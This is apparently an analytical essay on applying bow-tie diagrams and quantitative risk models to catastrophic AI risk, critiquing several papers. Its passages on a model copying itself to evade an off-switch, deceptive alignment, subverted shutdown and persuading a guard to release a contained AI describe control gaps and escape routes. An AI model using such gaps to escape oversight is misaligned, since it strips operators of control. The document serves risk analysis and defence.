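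The other example comes from *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024), a catalogue of measures for general-purpose AI. The example's top event is a model providing information on how to create biological weapons. Both examples are short illustrations of the method rather than finished safety analyses, but they show what researchers tend to call a barrier when they apply the method to AI. Some AI bow ties also include international governance.

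The table applies the tests to the controls in these diagrams.

| Control | Effect on the path |
|---|---|
| Red teaming | Yields information |
| Interpretability tools | Yield information |
| Limits on compute | Stop some paths, if somebody enforces them |
| Human oversight | Stops a path if a person can block an action in time; otherwise yields information |
| International governance | Supports barriers |
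| Shutdown protocols | Support a barrier, which also needs an alarm, someone with authority and a working switch |

**Red teaming** means attacking a model on purpose to find its weaknesses. Somebody still has to correct them or delay the model's release. A company that won't release a model until it has fixed what the testers found has something closer to a barrier, with red teaming as the "detect" part. This release gate can act only on weaknesses the testers found. After release, red teaming is more useful as a degradation control, because it can reveal that users have found ways around a filter. Gipiškis and colleagues note that one exercise may take several experts hundreds of hours, which limits how often a company can repeat it.

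**Interpretability tools** help researchers understand what happens inside a model. Touzet and colleagues describe the field's results so far as limited. Even a tool that reliably detected that an agent was deceiving its operators would not stop the agent. To make the tool part of a barrier, engineers would have to run it while the agent was working and connect it to a mechanism that halts the agent when the reading crosses a set level. They could audit the barrier by training some test models to deceive and counting how many it caught.

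**Limits on compute**, the processing power available to an AI system, are the strongest of Touzet and colleagues' three preventive barriers. If an operator caps the number of processors an agent can use, the agent cannot complete any plan that needs more. One threat in their diagram is an AI that rapidly improves itself, and a cap could stop this to the extent that the improvement depends on extra processors. Another is deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developers' goals. A deceptive model may need no extra computing power, so the cap may not stop it. A compute limit counts as a barrier only if something enforces it by blocking access to extra processors, so a law or company policy alone is not enough.

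**Human oversight** covers very different arrangements. If an agent cannot make a payment until a person approves it, the person and the payment system form an active barrier. If the person reads a record of payments the next morning, the record only provides information, although someone may act on it later. Touzet and colleagues place human oversight on the right side of their diagram, after people have already lost effective control. Because an agent that ignores its operators will not wait for their approval, oversight could work there only through a means of control that the agent has not escaped, and the diagram would have to show what that is.

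**International governance** supports AI barriers in the way a safety management system supports the barriers in a plant. A treaty cannot itself block an answer or switch off a server, but it could require companies to have filters. It could also reduce the competitive pressure that leads companies to weaken those filters, which would make it a degradation control. Governments would have a barrier if inspectors could detect a forbidden training run and had the power to stop it before it finished.

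**Shutdown protocols** describe what people should do in an emergency. Operators can audit the whole barrier by rehearsing the protocol and timing it. An internationally coordinated shutdown is harder to make effective because more people have to agree before anyone acts. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a developer cannot decommission a model once its weights have leaked, since other people control the copies. A protocol that works against an agent on the company's own servers could therefore be useless against a stolen model. Incident response similarly needs more than a written plan.

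Gipiškis and colleagues' example has a different problem. It lists customer identity checks and output censoring as reactive barriers, which act after the top event. But a provider can check customers before giving them access, and a censored answer never reaches the user. Both can prevent the top event, in which the model provides information on weapons, so they belong on the left. If the top event were the model *producing* the dangerous text, censoring would come after it. The team could choose either event, but should then place every barrier accordingly.

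Their preventive barriers are red teaming and filtering the training data. Filtering can qualify as a passive barrier if it leaves the model unable to give the dangerous advice, and testers can audit this by asking for the advice. Their list of causes includes a lack of fine-tuning, the further training that can teach a model to refuse. The UK Civil Aviation Authority warns against this mistake of listing a missing control as a threat.

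### Whether the tests are too strict for AI

Someone defending these longer lists could reply that AI controls are too new to be judged by tests from chemical plants. Gipiškis and colleagues mark some of the measures in their catalogue as experimental, including protocols for monitoring a model that may be working against its operators. Published studies often report some effect from such measures, but researchers know little about their drawbacks or still consider them to be at the research stage. The chemical industry also used bow ties for decades before the 2018 guide, so it seems unfair to expect AI companies to meet its standard immediately. A team that accepted only proven barriers might draw an almost empty diagram and forget about controls that deserve more work.

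The looser list, by Gipiškis and colleagues, covers "risk management measures", which they define as anything designed to lower risk, alone or in combination with other measures. Finding a risk counts under this definition, so red teaming belongs on the list. This is a sensible rule for a catalogue, since a company needs to find risks before it can control them.

The reply is less convincing as an objection to the tests, because most of the failures above have nothing to do with age. Even after fifty years of practice, red teaming would only find weaknesses. A new filter can detect a dangerous answer, decide to block it and block it. The auditability test requires a way to check the filter, not a long record of results. New controls do lack data on how often they fail and whether they fail together. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to multiply their failure rates, but a team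 can decide which controls could stop a path without those rates.

The project team's approach to plants also covers barriers that nobody has measured. The team suggests marking each barrier's current condition with a colour: green for effective, yellow for partly effective, red for not effective and white for no data. Many AI barriers would start white. The team prefers colours to numerical scores, which take a long time to develop and tempt people to game the system.

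An AI company could use the same approach and keep everything on its longer list. Controls that can stop a path would go on the main lines, in white until somebody has tested them. Training, policies and governance would go on side branches or in a separate description of the management system. Red teaming and interpretability could each be linked to the barrier they help check or improve. A count of the bars on a line would then include only controls that could stop the threat, even if nobody yet knew how well they worked.

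## The case for the bow tie as a map of controls

A team can draw a bow tie without knowing failure rates. This is a large advantage for AI because *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes the evidence on how well controls work for frontier AI (the most capable systems) as "severely limited". A company can still go through the diagram and ask what would stop each path. If nobody can name anything, the company has found a gap without estimating any probabilities.

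People who use the bow tie as a map want an AI company's managers and auditors to see where the controls are and where there are none.

### What a diagram adds to a list of safeguards

A bow tie shows which path each safeguard blocks, which a list of safeguards does not. Suppose an AI company has ten safeguards that all act on conversations with users, such as training the model to refuse dangerous requests, filtering its answers, and limiting how much each account can use it. In a bow tie, all ten bars would sit on the line for misuse through an account, and the line for theft of the weights would be bare. A manager with no technical background could see this gap, which is easy to miss in a long list.

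On the right side of the diagram, even a company that trusts its filter has to write down what it would do if someone got past it.

Koessler and Schuett thought that including the controls gives a more complete picture of the actual level of risk. They expected the diagram to help a company explain its risks to its leadership or to auditors, and said a bow tie takes less time than most other techniques. But they gave it only their middle rating, "recommended", along with three other techniques. They "strongly recommended" three and "encouraged" the other three. They advised starting with a bow tie and, for complex issues, moving to the more elaborate STPA, which examines control and feedback between the parts of a system.

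Koessler and Schuett, writing in 2023, cite a 2022 attempt to use a bow tie to map the controls against deploying a harmful AI system. Gipiškis and colleagues later included the method in their catalogue for people drafting AI standards and codes of practice, which they placed in the public domain so that drafters could copy it. They explain what a bow tie is but deliberately don't say when a company should use one.

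Touzet and colleagues support the map for a different reason. They find that published scenarios of AI harm usually cover one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, and do not follow the whole chain from hazard to harm. They want each scenario to name the source of the harm, the conditions it needs, the events in between, the points where barriers may succeed or fail, and the final outcome. A finished bow tie contains most of this. But they think a map is not enough, because scenarios without estimates cannot support real decisions about trade-offs.

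### A model that copies itself and users who get round rate limits

Koessler and Schuett sketch two bow ties for an AI company. In one, a model copies itself during or just after training. In the other, users bypass the safeguards on an API, the interface that other software uses to send requests to a model. Their main example of a safeguard is a rate limit, which caps how many requests a user can send in a given time. Each user's software identifies itself with an API key, a code that works like a password.

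| Part | The model copies itself | Users get round rate limits |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | The model has access to the training software or to extra hardware, or persuades people to give it access | Users open several accounts, steal other people's API keys, or use one key on several devices at once |
| Preventive controls | Air gaps; access that several people must approve | Authentication; limits for each network address; limits on devices for each key |
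| Consequences | Copies evade the off-switch; nobody knows whether the company has found every copy; nobody notices at all | Users train other models on large numbers of outputs |
| Mitigative controls | Physical access controls; software that detects copies; incident response plans | Alerts for abnormal use; human review; suspension of accounts |

The left side of the self-copying example works well. An air gap disconnects the training computers from outside networks, which keeps the model from reaching hardware elsewhere. If several people must approve any new access, the model cannot obtain it by persuading one employee.

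The right side has a gap on the line to a copy that evades the off-switch. Software may detect the copy, and access controls may keep it from spreading to more machines, but neither stops it from running. An incident response plan could stop it if the plan gave somebody the authority and the means to shut down the machine. If the copy has reached a computer that the company does not own, the company may have neither. Koessler and Schuett do not point out this gap, but it is easy to see in their example.

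The example also stops before any harm occurs. A copy that nobody notices is dangerous because of what it might do next, and the diagram does not include that. Failures to notice a copy or to find them all would be better drawn as degradation factors that weaken the response. To assess catastrophic risk, a team would have to extend the lines on the right to an attack, a theft or some other harm to people.

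In the rate limit example, the controls cover some versions of a threat and miss others. A limit for each network address can catch a person who runs ten accounts from one office, but not someone who spreads the accounts over hundreds of addresses. The team would then have to look for other controls on that line of the diagram. An identity check on each new customer might stop this person, if the company's authentication includes one.

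On the right, alerts, review and suspension can cut off a user who is collecting outputs to train another model, but the provider cannot take back the outputs the user already has. The map therefore leads us to ask how many outputs somebody would need to train a useful copy, and how many they could collect before a reviewer suspended the account. Koessler and Schuett note that researchers had already trained models this way, presumably legally. Whether the new model is dangerous depends on which abilities it acquires, so this example too would need a longer right side to reach a catastrophe.

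### A study in which 35 developers drew bow ties

Both of these examples came from researchers. In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) had people who build AI products draw their own bow ties. They interviewed 35 IBM developers from different product teams, all of whom worked on AI agents for users and had already tried to address the risks. The most common fields were customer support, information technology and internal corporate services.

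Each developer first filled in a questionnaire about the product and its risks. In an online interview of about an hour, the developer discussed these risks and ranked five of them. The developer then chose a risk that the team had tried to mitigate and placed it at the centre of a bow tie on a shared digital whiteboard. The interviewer asked for the causes, then for the preventive controls the team had applied to each cause. The interviewer next asked for the consequences and the "protective" controls, another name for mitigative barriers. The interviewer also asked about the difficulties and trade-offs of each control.

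Lee and colleagues grouped the controls by strategy and did not report how many were preventive and how many protective. The last column of the table is an inference from how each control works, assuming the top event is that *an agent takes a harmful action*.

| Control | Developers who described it | Example | Probable side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed workflows, responses or output formats | 15 | The agent follows a predefined workflow | Preventive |
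| Checks on the agent's work | 14 | A second agent checks whether an explanation matches the recommended steps | Preventive if the check comes before the action |
| Traces, notices and source references | 13 | Users can see which sources the agent relied on | Neither, unless somebody acts on the information |
| Filters on data going in and out | 11 | Software masks personal details | Preventive |
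| Access control | 9 | An agent with confidential sales data may not pass it to Google Search | Preventive |
| Limits on tools and surroundings | 8 | Users can undo whatever the agent does | Limits are preventive; undoing is mitigative |
| Human approval | 7 | The agent asks before it runs a deletion function | Preventive |
| Time and budget limits | 3 | The software stops an agent after too many attempts | Either, depending on when the limit applies |

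Fourteen developers also relied on ordinary software practices such as backups, code review and monitoring. Backups and actions that users can undo are among the few clearly mitigative controls in the study. The published groups may not show every control that developers drew on the right side of their diagrams, so this does not prove that they neglected that side. A count of controls on each side would have been valuable.

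The developers admitted that some of their controls were weak. Seventeen worried that the controls behaved inconsistently, often because the controls themselves ran on language models. One pointed out that adding such a control also adds another point of failure. Thirteen said that agents were too new for mature controls to exist, and one developer called their own team's disclaimer "a crappy solution". Many controls also worked by taking away what made the agent useful, such as its freedom to choose its own steps. Twelve developers described a trade-off between mitigation and the agent's performance.

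These answers suggest that going through a diagram control by control can bring out doubts that a list of safeguards would not show. But the interviewer asked directly about difficulties, so the questions may have done more than the diagram to bring out these doubts. The study gives better evidence that the method is easy to use, because developers completed a bow tie in an interview that also covered two other topics, although they had an interviewer to guide them.

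Lee and colleagues' study is less informative about catastrophic risk. The developers mostly worried about problems close to the product, such as inaccurate results, leaked data and actions that nobody could explain. They came from one company and, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, may have been unusually aware of risk. The instructions also told them to put a "risk" at the centre, but didn't require it to be a moment when somebody loses control. Some of the risks they had ranked, such as incomplete evaluation of an agent, are lasting conditions with no such moment.

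### Whether drawing the diagram reveals missing controls

In the IBM interviews, developers chose risks they had already tried to mitigate, and the interviewer asked which controls they had applied. The exercise was therefore likely to record what the teams already knew, and it did not test whether a bow tie reveals gaps.

Koessler and Schuett concede that a bow tie may often only make existing knowledge explicit and not generate any. Their own advice supports this, since they suggest that teams take the causes for the diagram from two other techniques: the fishbone method, in which people keep asking why an event might occur, and causal mapping, in which a group draws how events influence one another. A team that follows this advice will have found most of its threats before it starts the bow tie.

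Writing down what people already know can still reveal a gap if each person knows only part of it. In an AI company, one team may run the filters, another the servers that hold the weights, and a third the customer accounts. Each may assume that another team covers a certain path. In Lee and colleagues' study, 15 of the 35 developers described limited ownership of risks that came from another team's component or seemed to fall outside their own job. One depended on a tool with a vulnerability that the team responsible for the tool did not prioritize. If both teams had drawn the diagram together, they would have had to decide who owned the barrier. The study could not show whether drawing it together would have helped, because each developer drew alone with the interviewer.

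A bow tie shows some gaps in control more clearly than others. If the team has drawn a path and no bar crosses it, anyone can see the gap. A control that exists but does not work is harder to spot, because its bar looks like any other until somebody tests the control. The drilling contractor's diagram with 52 barriers shows how badly a diagram full of controls can mislead. A bow tie also cannot show that controls are missing from a path nobody has thought of.

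Paths that nobody has thought of are a particular worry for frontier AI. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, possible events are hard to identify because there is little historical experience and the ways people use the systems change quickly. The consequences are hard to identify too. Existing catalogues of controls, such as the one by Gipiškis and colleagues, can suggest controls for a path only after the team has identified it.

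A team can use a bow tie to find accident paths it has not yet experienced. *Improving Pallet Mover Safety in the Manufacturing Industry* (2018) is about pallet mover accidents at a Belgian factory. The factory had based its preventive measures on its own past accidents, which left out all the others that could happen, and most of its recommendations concerned the behaviour of individual workers. The researchers chose bow ties instead and argued for including published research and national accident data, which cover events that a single factory may never have had.

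This only partly supports the claim, because the wider data could have improved the old method too. The researchers attribute the focus on individual workers to how the factory had applied its technique, not to the technique itself. An AI company would also struggle to copy the most useful step, because it has no long national record of catastrophic AI accidents to consult.

A hospital project planned something closer to a test. *A Socio-Technical Exploration for Reducing & Mitigating the Risk of Retained Foreign Objects* (2018) concerns items, such as swabs, that staff accidentally leave inside patients. The researchers intended to draw one bow tie of the controls "as-is" and another of the controls "to-be". A mistake in counting the instruments would go on the left, and an X-ray after surgery would be a control on the right. Comparing the two diagrams would show which controls the hospital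 lacked. The paper only describes the plan, so it doesn't show whether drawing the diagrams would have helped staff find anything they had missed.

Aviation has much more experience with the method. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's (CAA) *Using bowtie outputs to support risk management* recommends linking each control to a named post holder and says the diagrams give senior managers an overview of their risks. Naming a person would also be useful at an AI company, because a barrier without an owner is easy to neglect. The CAA drew up a set of shared bow ties with industry specialists, and reports in *Where did bowtie come from* that they promoted a common understanding of risk and supported safety improvements. A map of controls needs upkeep, though, and the CAA has since withdrawn the templates while it redevelops them.

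These are the regulator's own claims about a method it promotes. *Safety analysis over time* (2017), a paper on investigating harm in health care, credits aviation with using bow ties extensively to identify and communicate risk effectively, but it does not test the claim. The process industry's long use of the method is indirect evidence. It suggests that engineers find the diagram helpful, but does not show that they find more gaps with it than without it.

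Testing directly whether drawing a bow tie helps teams find missing controls would take fairly few resources. Researchers could give several teams the same description of an AI system and ask them to list the missing controls. Half of the teams would draw a bow tie first, and the other half would have the same time and information but no diagram. Outside experts who did not know which teams had drawn one could then judge how many of the listed gaps were real. Without such a result, the claim that bow ties reveal missing controls is plausible for paths the team already knows, and weak for dangers nobody has thought of.

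### Use by developers and regulators

At least one AI provider publishes reasoning that resembles part of a bow tie. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework in which the provider first identifies catastrophic outcomes and then maps "the potential causal pathways that could produce them". The provider describes threat scenarios that could be enough to cause each outcome, and sets its risk thresholds by how far a frontier model would uniquely enable someone to carry out one of these scenarios. The framework includes only risks that have an identifiable causal pathway with at least one threat scenario the provider can simulate.

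A team could turn this reasoning into a bow tie by choosing a top event on each pathway and marking the controls on both sides of it. The extra work would be worthwhile because the map would show the company which pathways its protections cover, while a threshold only marks when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger ones.

Companies have a good reason not to publish a complete bow tie. Koessler and Schuett warn that some of these diagrams would need strong protection because they contain information attackers could exploit. An attacker could use the diagram to find lines with no barriers, just as an auditor could. A company could show the full diagram to its leadership and to auditors under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a version that leaves out the weak points. Public documents are therefore a poor guide to how many companies use bow ties internally. Koessler and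 Schuett assumed in 2023 that some companies were already using some of the ten techniques, but did not say which.

Regulation gives developers another reason to draw the paths. According to Touzet and colleagues, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI calls on the companies that sign it to model systemic risks, which are risks to society as a whole, for example to public health or security. They define risk modelling as combining scenarios with estimates of how likely and severe the harm would be. A bow tie without numbers would supply the scenarios and the place of each control, but a company would still have to produce the estimates.

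### How a bow tie can feed a safety case

A bow tie shows where a control is supposed to act, but not the evidence that it works. A company can present that evidence in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

For the misuse diagram, the main claim might be that people who intend mass harm cannot get usable help from the model. The company can build the argument for this claim from the parts of the bow tie. Each threat becomes a narrower claim, for example that nobody can get this help through an account, or that nobody can steal the weights. Each barrier on the threat's line supports that claim. The evidence for a filter might be the results of a test in which experts tried to get past it. A degradation factor becomes an objection that the company has to answer. If new phrasings can weaken the filter, the company has to show that it finds them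 and retrains the filter quickly enough. The right side of the diagram supports a second claim, that the harm would be limited if the main claim turned out to be wrong.

If a line in the diagram has no barrier, the company has no control to cite in its safety argument. It can then add a barrier, narrow the uses it claims are safe, or admit that it is accepting the risk. An auditor who has both the diagram and the safety argument can check that the argument covers every line.

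Touzet and colleagues argue that companies need risk models as well as safety cases. A safety case is not meant to cover every scenario or estimate the likelihood and severity of harm, so they want risk models to inform safety cases, not be replaced by them. A company could write a convincing argument about its filter and never mention that a thief might copy the weights. Comparing the argument with the bow tie would make the omission obvious, but only if somebody had drawn the line for theft. If the team had missed that path, the safety case would probably miss it too, and the evidence for the other paths could make the argument look more complete than it was.

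## The case for calculating the risk of catastrophe

A bow tie without numbers can show that a path has no barrier, but not which of two poorly guarded paths is more dangerous or whether the remaining risk is small enough to accept. Researchers who want to calculate the risk think these questions are too important to answer by impression, even if the first numbers are rough.

The invented misuse example shows how a company can use numbers to rank barriers, which it could not do from the diagram alone. Failure rates on a line multiply, so halving any one of them halves the top events from that line. On the account line, the filter fails in 5% of attempts and the identity check in 50%, but halving either rate cuts the total from 0.133 top events a year to about 0.07. Halving a failure rate on the theft line cuts it only to 0.129. To reduce top events, the company should therefore look for the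 least expensive way to halve a failure rate on the account line.

Numbers also allow a company or regulator to compare the risk with a limit. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from aviation. The US Federal Aviation Administration requires that failures which would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight. AI law has begun to specify how much harm counts as catastrophic. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson and colleagues) notes that California's SB 53 sets the threshold at more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage from an event. A limit like the one in aviation would also set how often such an event may happen.

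AI companies mostly set thresholds for what a model can do, and add safeguards when a model crosses one. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) object that nobody measures the risk itself under this system. Companies therefore cannot know how much the safeguards reduce the risk, or whether that is enough.

A numerical forecast is also easier to prove wrong. A company's prediction that AI will "significantly" increase the damage from cyberattacks is consistent with almost any outcome. If the company instead predicts a tenfold increase and damage stays flat, the forecast was wrong and somebody has to find the mistake. Experts who disagree about the total risk can also trace their disagreement to the input that caused it.

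Supporters of calculation do not claim that numbers are automatically more accurate. Touzet and colleagues warn that people give too much weight to figures that look precise, and that an estimate is only as good as its assumptions. A calculation also does not settle what to do. Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* separates the analysis, which should not depend on what the decision maker wants, from the decision, which also depends on how much risk that person will accept.

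### A fault tree with no probabilities

Barrett and Baum (2017), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built a structure for such a calculation but put no probabilities in it. Their fault tree explains how an artificial superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in all respects, could cause a global catastrophe. They considered one route, in which people build a "seed" AI that creates successively more intelligent versions of itself. Six conditions must all hold:

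1. Superintelligence of this kind is possible, and people are capable of starting the process.
2. A project builds the seed AI.
3. Containment fails, and the AI gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world.
4. Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate joins the six conditions, so preventing any one of them would prevent the catastrophe. Further branches show how each condition could arise. For example, the seed AI could have a new design or be a software copy of a human brain.

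Barrett and Baum combined the tree with *influence diagrams*, which show how a decision could change the chance of an event. They considered five interventions: having boards review risky research, doing more safety research, enhancing human abilities with technology, confining the AI, and using some AIs to restrain others. Not every intervention is sure to help; for example, enhanced humans might keep up with an AI, but they might also build an unsafe one.

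The analysis leaves out the probabilities because many were highly uncertain, and estimating them rigorously would have taken much more research. An AND gate multiplies the probabilities of its conditions, so differences in them compound. To use invented values, if each of the six conditions had a 50% chance, given the ones before it, the probability of catastrophe would be 1.6%. At 90% each, it would be 53%. Two experts could therefore disagree moderately about every condition and reach estimates of the probability of catastrophe that differ by a factor of more than thirty.

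The tree also ends at the catastrophe, so it has no right side for responses. Barrett and Baum treat loss of control as a step toward catastrophe. They assume that people losing control of their own future is not in itself a catastrophe, though they admit that others may disagree.

### How SaferAI turns expert judgement into numbers

SaferAI, the research organisation where most of Touzet and colleagues work, has developed a way to fill in the missing values. Its method is easiest to follow for cyberattacks, where it calculates:

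Expected harm a year = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20 criminal groups each make 5 attempts a year, succeed 4% of the time and cause $10 million in damage per success. Together they would cause $40 million in damage a year. If AI raised the number of groups to 30, the attempts per group to 6, the success rate to 5% and the damage per success to $12 million, the annual damage would be $108 million. That is 2.7 times the original amount, even though none of the four factors rose by more than half.

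The analysts first use past incidents and statistics to estimate each input for a world in which attackers get no real help from AI. They then estimate how much AI changes each input. Since little direct evidence exists, Murray and colleagues use a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, and ask experts to connect its results to the real world. They typically ask how likely a criminal group with full access to a model is to develop a certain type of malware if a given coding task is the hardest the model can reliably solve. They repeat the question for about five tasks of increasing difficulty. When a new model appears, the analysts can use its benchmark score to find an estimate without gathering the experts again.

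The experts follow a version of the Delphi method, a structured way to combine judgements. Each expert makes an estimate alone, the group discusses the results, and each expert may then revise their estimate. An estimate consists of a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and the expert's confidence that the true value lies between those two.

A *Monte Carlo simulation* then carries this uncertainty through to the result. A computer draws a value for every input from its range, calculates the total, and repeats this thousands of times. The simulation adds no new knowledge about the inputs, so the spread of the totals shows how uncertain the result is only if the ranges and the way the computer draws from them are realistic.

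Murray and colleagues tested whether expert review catches bad inputs. They gave a cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities to check and secretly falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them. He objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, in a field with plenty of past attacks for comparison. False probabilities would be harder to spot for events that have never happened.

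The cyber study applies the method to nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states. Nine experts made estimates for one of these kinds. For the others, Murray and colleagues experimented with language models simulating experts, and had one human expert check for implausible values. The best AI systems in 2025, when the study was done, raised the estimated risk for seven of the nine kinds. No single input accounted for the increase across attacks.

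The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chance of success, and they disagreed more as the benchmark tasks became harder. The estimates are therefore least certain for the most capable models, which matter most for catastrophic risk. The simulated experts tended to give lower totals than the humans and were more confident, so they may not be a safe substitute. The study also used hacking benchmarks to estimate the effect of AI on steps such as deceiving an employee, because it had no suitable benchmark for those steps. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions yet.

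Cybercrime risk is relatively easy to calculate because analysts can use data from years of attacks to estimate the risk without AI, and can measure the harm in dollars. Loss of control has no such baseline because the risk does not exist without AI.

### Bayesian networks and a workshop of 22 experts

Multiplying average values can give the wrong total when one cause changes several inputs at once. Suppose a model has an even chance of being strong or weak at hacking. If it is strong, attackers make 100 attempts a year and 10% succeed. If it is weak, they make 20 attempts and 2% succeed. The expected number of successes is 5.2 a year, halfway between 10 and 0.4. An analyst who multiplies the average number of attempts, 60, by the average success rate, 6%, gets only 3.6. (The numbers are invented.)

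A *Bayesian network* avoids this error by including the shared cause in the diagram. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and arrows run from causes to effects. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values its causes can take. In the example, arrows would run from the model's hacking ability to both the attempts and the success rate. When new evidence arrives, such as a test result, the analyst can update the node for hacking ability and recalculate everything that depends on it.

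The tables soon become large. An event with ten yes-or-no causes needs 1,024 rows, and experts would have to estimate many of them. A standard network also cannot contain a loop, so it cannot directly show attackers and defenders responding to each other.

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes using Bayesian networks to set risk thresholds, with phishing as its case study. Jackson and colleagues later compared this approach with SaferAI's in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop of 22 experts. People who developed each approach helped write the comparison, so it is not an outside review.

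SaferAI starts with particular attacks and estimates how much damage each would cause. The threshold approach models a wider system, including its defences, and estimates whether a threat has crossed a threshold that should trigger a response, such as an audit or a pause in deployment. SaferAI also represents its attacks with a Bayesian network, so the two differ more in purpose than in mathematics. The workshop paper predicts that the field will need several models, because a model that is good at detecting when risk crosses a threshold may be poor at showing which safeguard would reduce it most.

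Both approaches have trouble with dependence between inputs. According to the workshop paper, most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, although this is "rarely justified". For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at helping it avoid detection. Five inputs form 10 pairs that could be related, and ten inputs form 45. Analysts may not know enough to estimate all of these links, so a simpler risk model can be more reliable than a detailed one.

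A team can model only some of the ways in which AI could cause harm, so many current methods may produce a lower bound on the risk. A lower bound can show that the risk is too high, but not that it is low enough. Suppose a regulator allows one catastrophe in a million years, and a model of three scenarios gives one in a thousand years. If the estimates are sound, the risk exceeds the limit, whatever the team left out. If the model had given one in ten million years, the regulator still could not conclude that the system was safe, because the omitted scenarios could bring the total risk above the limit.

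An insurer can compare a flood model with past floods, but nobody can yet check these totals against experience because the AI catastrophes in the models have not happened. Researchers can instead test parts of a model, for example by giving novice hackers a task with and without an AI system and comparing the improvement with the experts' estimate. The workshop paper also suggests comparing several models built on different assumptions. Their estimates of the expected damage may differ widely even if they rank the possible safeguards in the same order, and that ranking may be all a company needs to decide where to spend its money.

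### A bow tie that calculates loss of control

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI* (2026) applies the calculation to a complete bow tie. The preprint, posted in June 2026, has not been peer reviewed. It claims to be the first public and fully quantified assessment of this risk to combine a bow tie, fault and event trees, and Monte Carlo simulation. Gomez had already explored Monte Carlo simulation for the same risk in *A Monte Carlo Simulation for estimating the risk of loss of control*, a four-week project for a 2024 course.

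The preprint's top event is the loss of human control over an advanced AI that can pursue strategies of its own, at any time up to 2070. Each of six threats has a probability before any barrier acts, and each barrier has a probability of failure on demand. The model uses three formulas:

- **Top event:** multiply each threat's probability by the failure rates of its preventive barriers, then add the six results.
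- **Each consequence:** multiply the probability of the top event by the failure rates of that consequence's mitigative barriers.
- **Expected severity:** multiply the probability of each consequence by a severity score from 1 to 10, then add the six results.

The table gives the preprint's most likely values. The last column is a recalculation that does not appear in the preprint, and its rows do not add up exactly because of rounding.

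| Threat | Probability before barriers | Preventive barriers and their failure rates | Contribution to the top event (recalculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid self-improvement | 15% | Containment 60%; limits on compute 40%; alignment techniques 45% | 1.6% |
| Seeking power and resources | 18% | Red teaming and audits 50%; international governance 55%; limits on compute 40% | 2.0% |
| Deceptive alignment | 20% | Training to accept correction 60%; interpretability and monitoring 50%; alignment techniques 45% | 2.7% |
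| Locked-in values | 12% | Oversight and value updates 55%; interpretability and monitoring 50%; alignment techniques 45% | 1.5% |
| Subverted shutdown mechanisms | 14% | Hardware failsafe 65%; spare kill switches 60%; limits on compute 40% | 2.2% |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | Access control and licensing 45%; international governance 55% | 2.5% |
| Total | | | 12.4% |

Each input also has a low and a high value. For every barrier, these are ten percentage points below and above the most likely value. The simulation draws each input from a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at the low and high values. After 1,000 runs, the median probability of losing control was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

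The preprint then set groups of inputs to their low and high values. Changing the probabilities of all six threats together had the largest effect, with results ranging from 8.2% to 17.9%. Alignment techniques had the second largest, with results ranging from 11.5% to 14.1%. International governance and shutdown mechanisms each changed the result by about 5% to 6% of its value, and access control by about 4%.

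The inputs are poorly supported. They come from books, surveys, reports and web pages, most of which were not written to estimate them. According to the preprint's notes, no direct quotation supports the figure or its range for 11 of the 17 preventive barrier entries. The 60% failure rate for containment, for example, relies on informal experiments in which one person played an AI and tried to persuade another, who played its guard, to let it out. These experiments suggest that a guard can be persuaded, but they don't support a rate of 60%.

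The preprint also cites agreement with earlier expert estimates as support for its result. But it used some of the same estimates to choose its inputs, including the philosopher Toby Ord's one-in-ten chance of catastrophe from unaligned AI, so an output close to 10% is not independent confirmation.

Red teaming and international governance also fail the tests for a barrier, yet in the model each stops about half of the threats that reach it. Removing both from the calculation raises the total from 12.4% to 19.7%.

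### Recalculating the interval and the severity score

The figures in this part are also recalculated from the preprint's table of inputs, unless described as published. The most likely values give 12.4%, close to the published median of 12.8%. Most of the difference arises because the ranges for several threats extend further above the most likely value than below it, which raises the simulated results. Adding the six paths assumes that no two can occur together, but this also makes little difference, since treating them as independent and using the formula for an OR gate gives 11.8%.

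The interval is a bigger problem. Setting every input to the low end of its range gives 4.3%, and setting them all to the high end gives 30.1%. The published interval is much narrower because the simulation draws each input independently. In a typical run, some inputs come out too high and others too low, so the errors mostly cancel. An approximate calculation that uses the same ranges and assumes independent errors gives an interval of about 11% to 15%, close to the published one.

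Errors in these inputs are unlikely to be independent. If researchers are too optimistic about how well people can control advanced AI, they are probably too optimistic about containment, monitoring and kill switches. Yet the simulation assumes that errors in the 23 inputs on the left side are unrelated to one another. It even draws separate values for the same control when it appears on several lines, so in a single run, alignment techniques could fail 36% of the time against self-improvement and 54% of the time against deception.

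The two extreme results require every input to be at the end of its range, so they do not form a 90% interval. A fairer comparison assumes that all the errors move together but keeps only the middle 90% of the results. This gives an interval from about 6% to 23%, more than five times as wide as the published one. The errors are probably partly correlated. The published interval is narrow mainly because the computer drew each input independently, though the preprint takes the narrowness as a sign that the model is robust.

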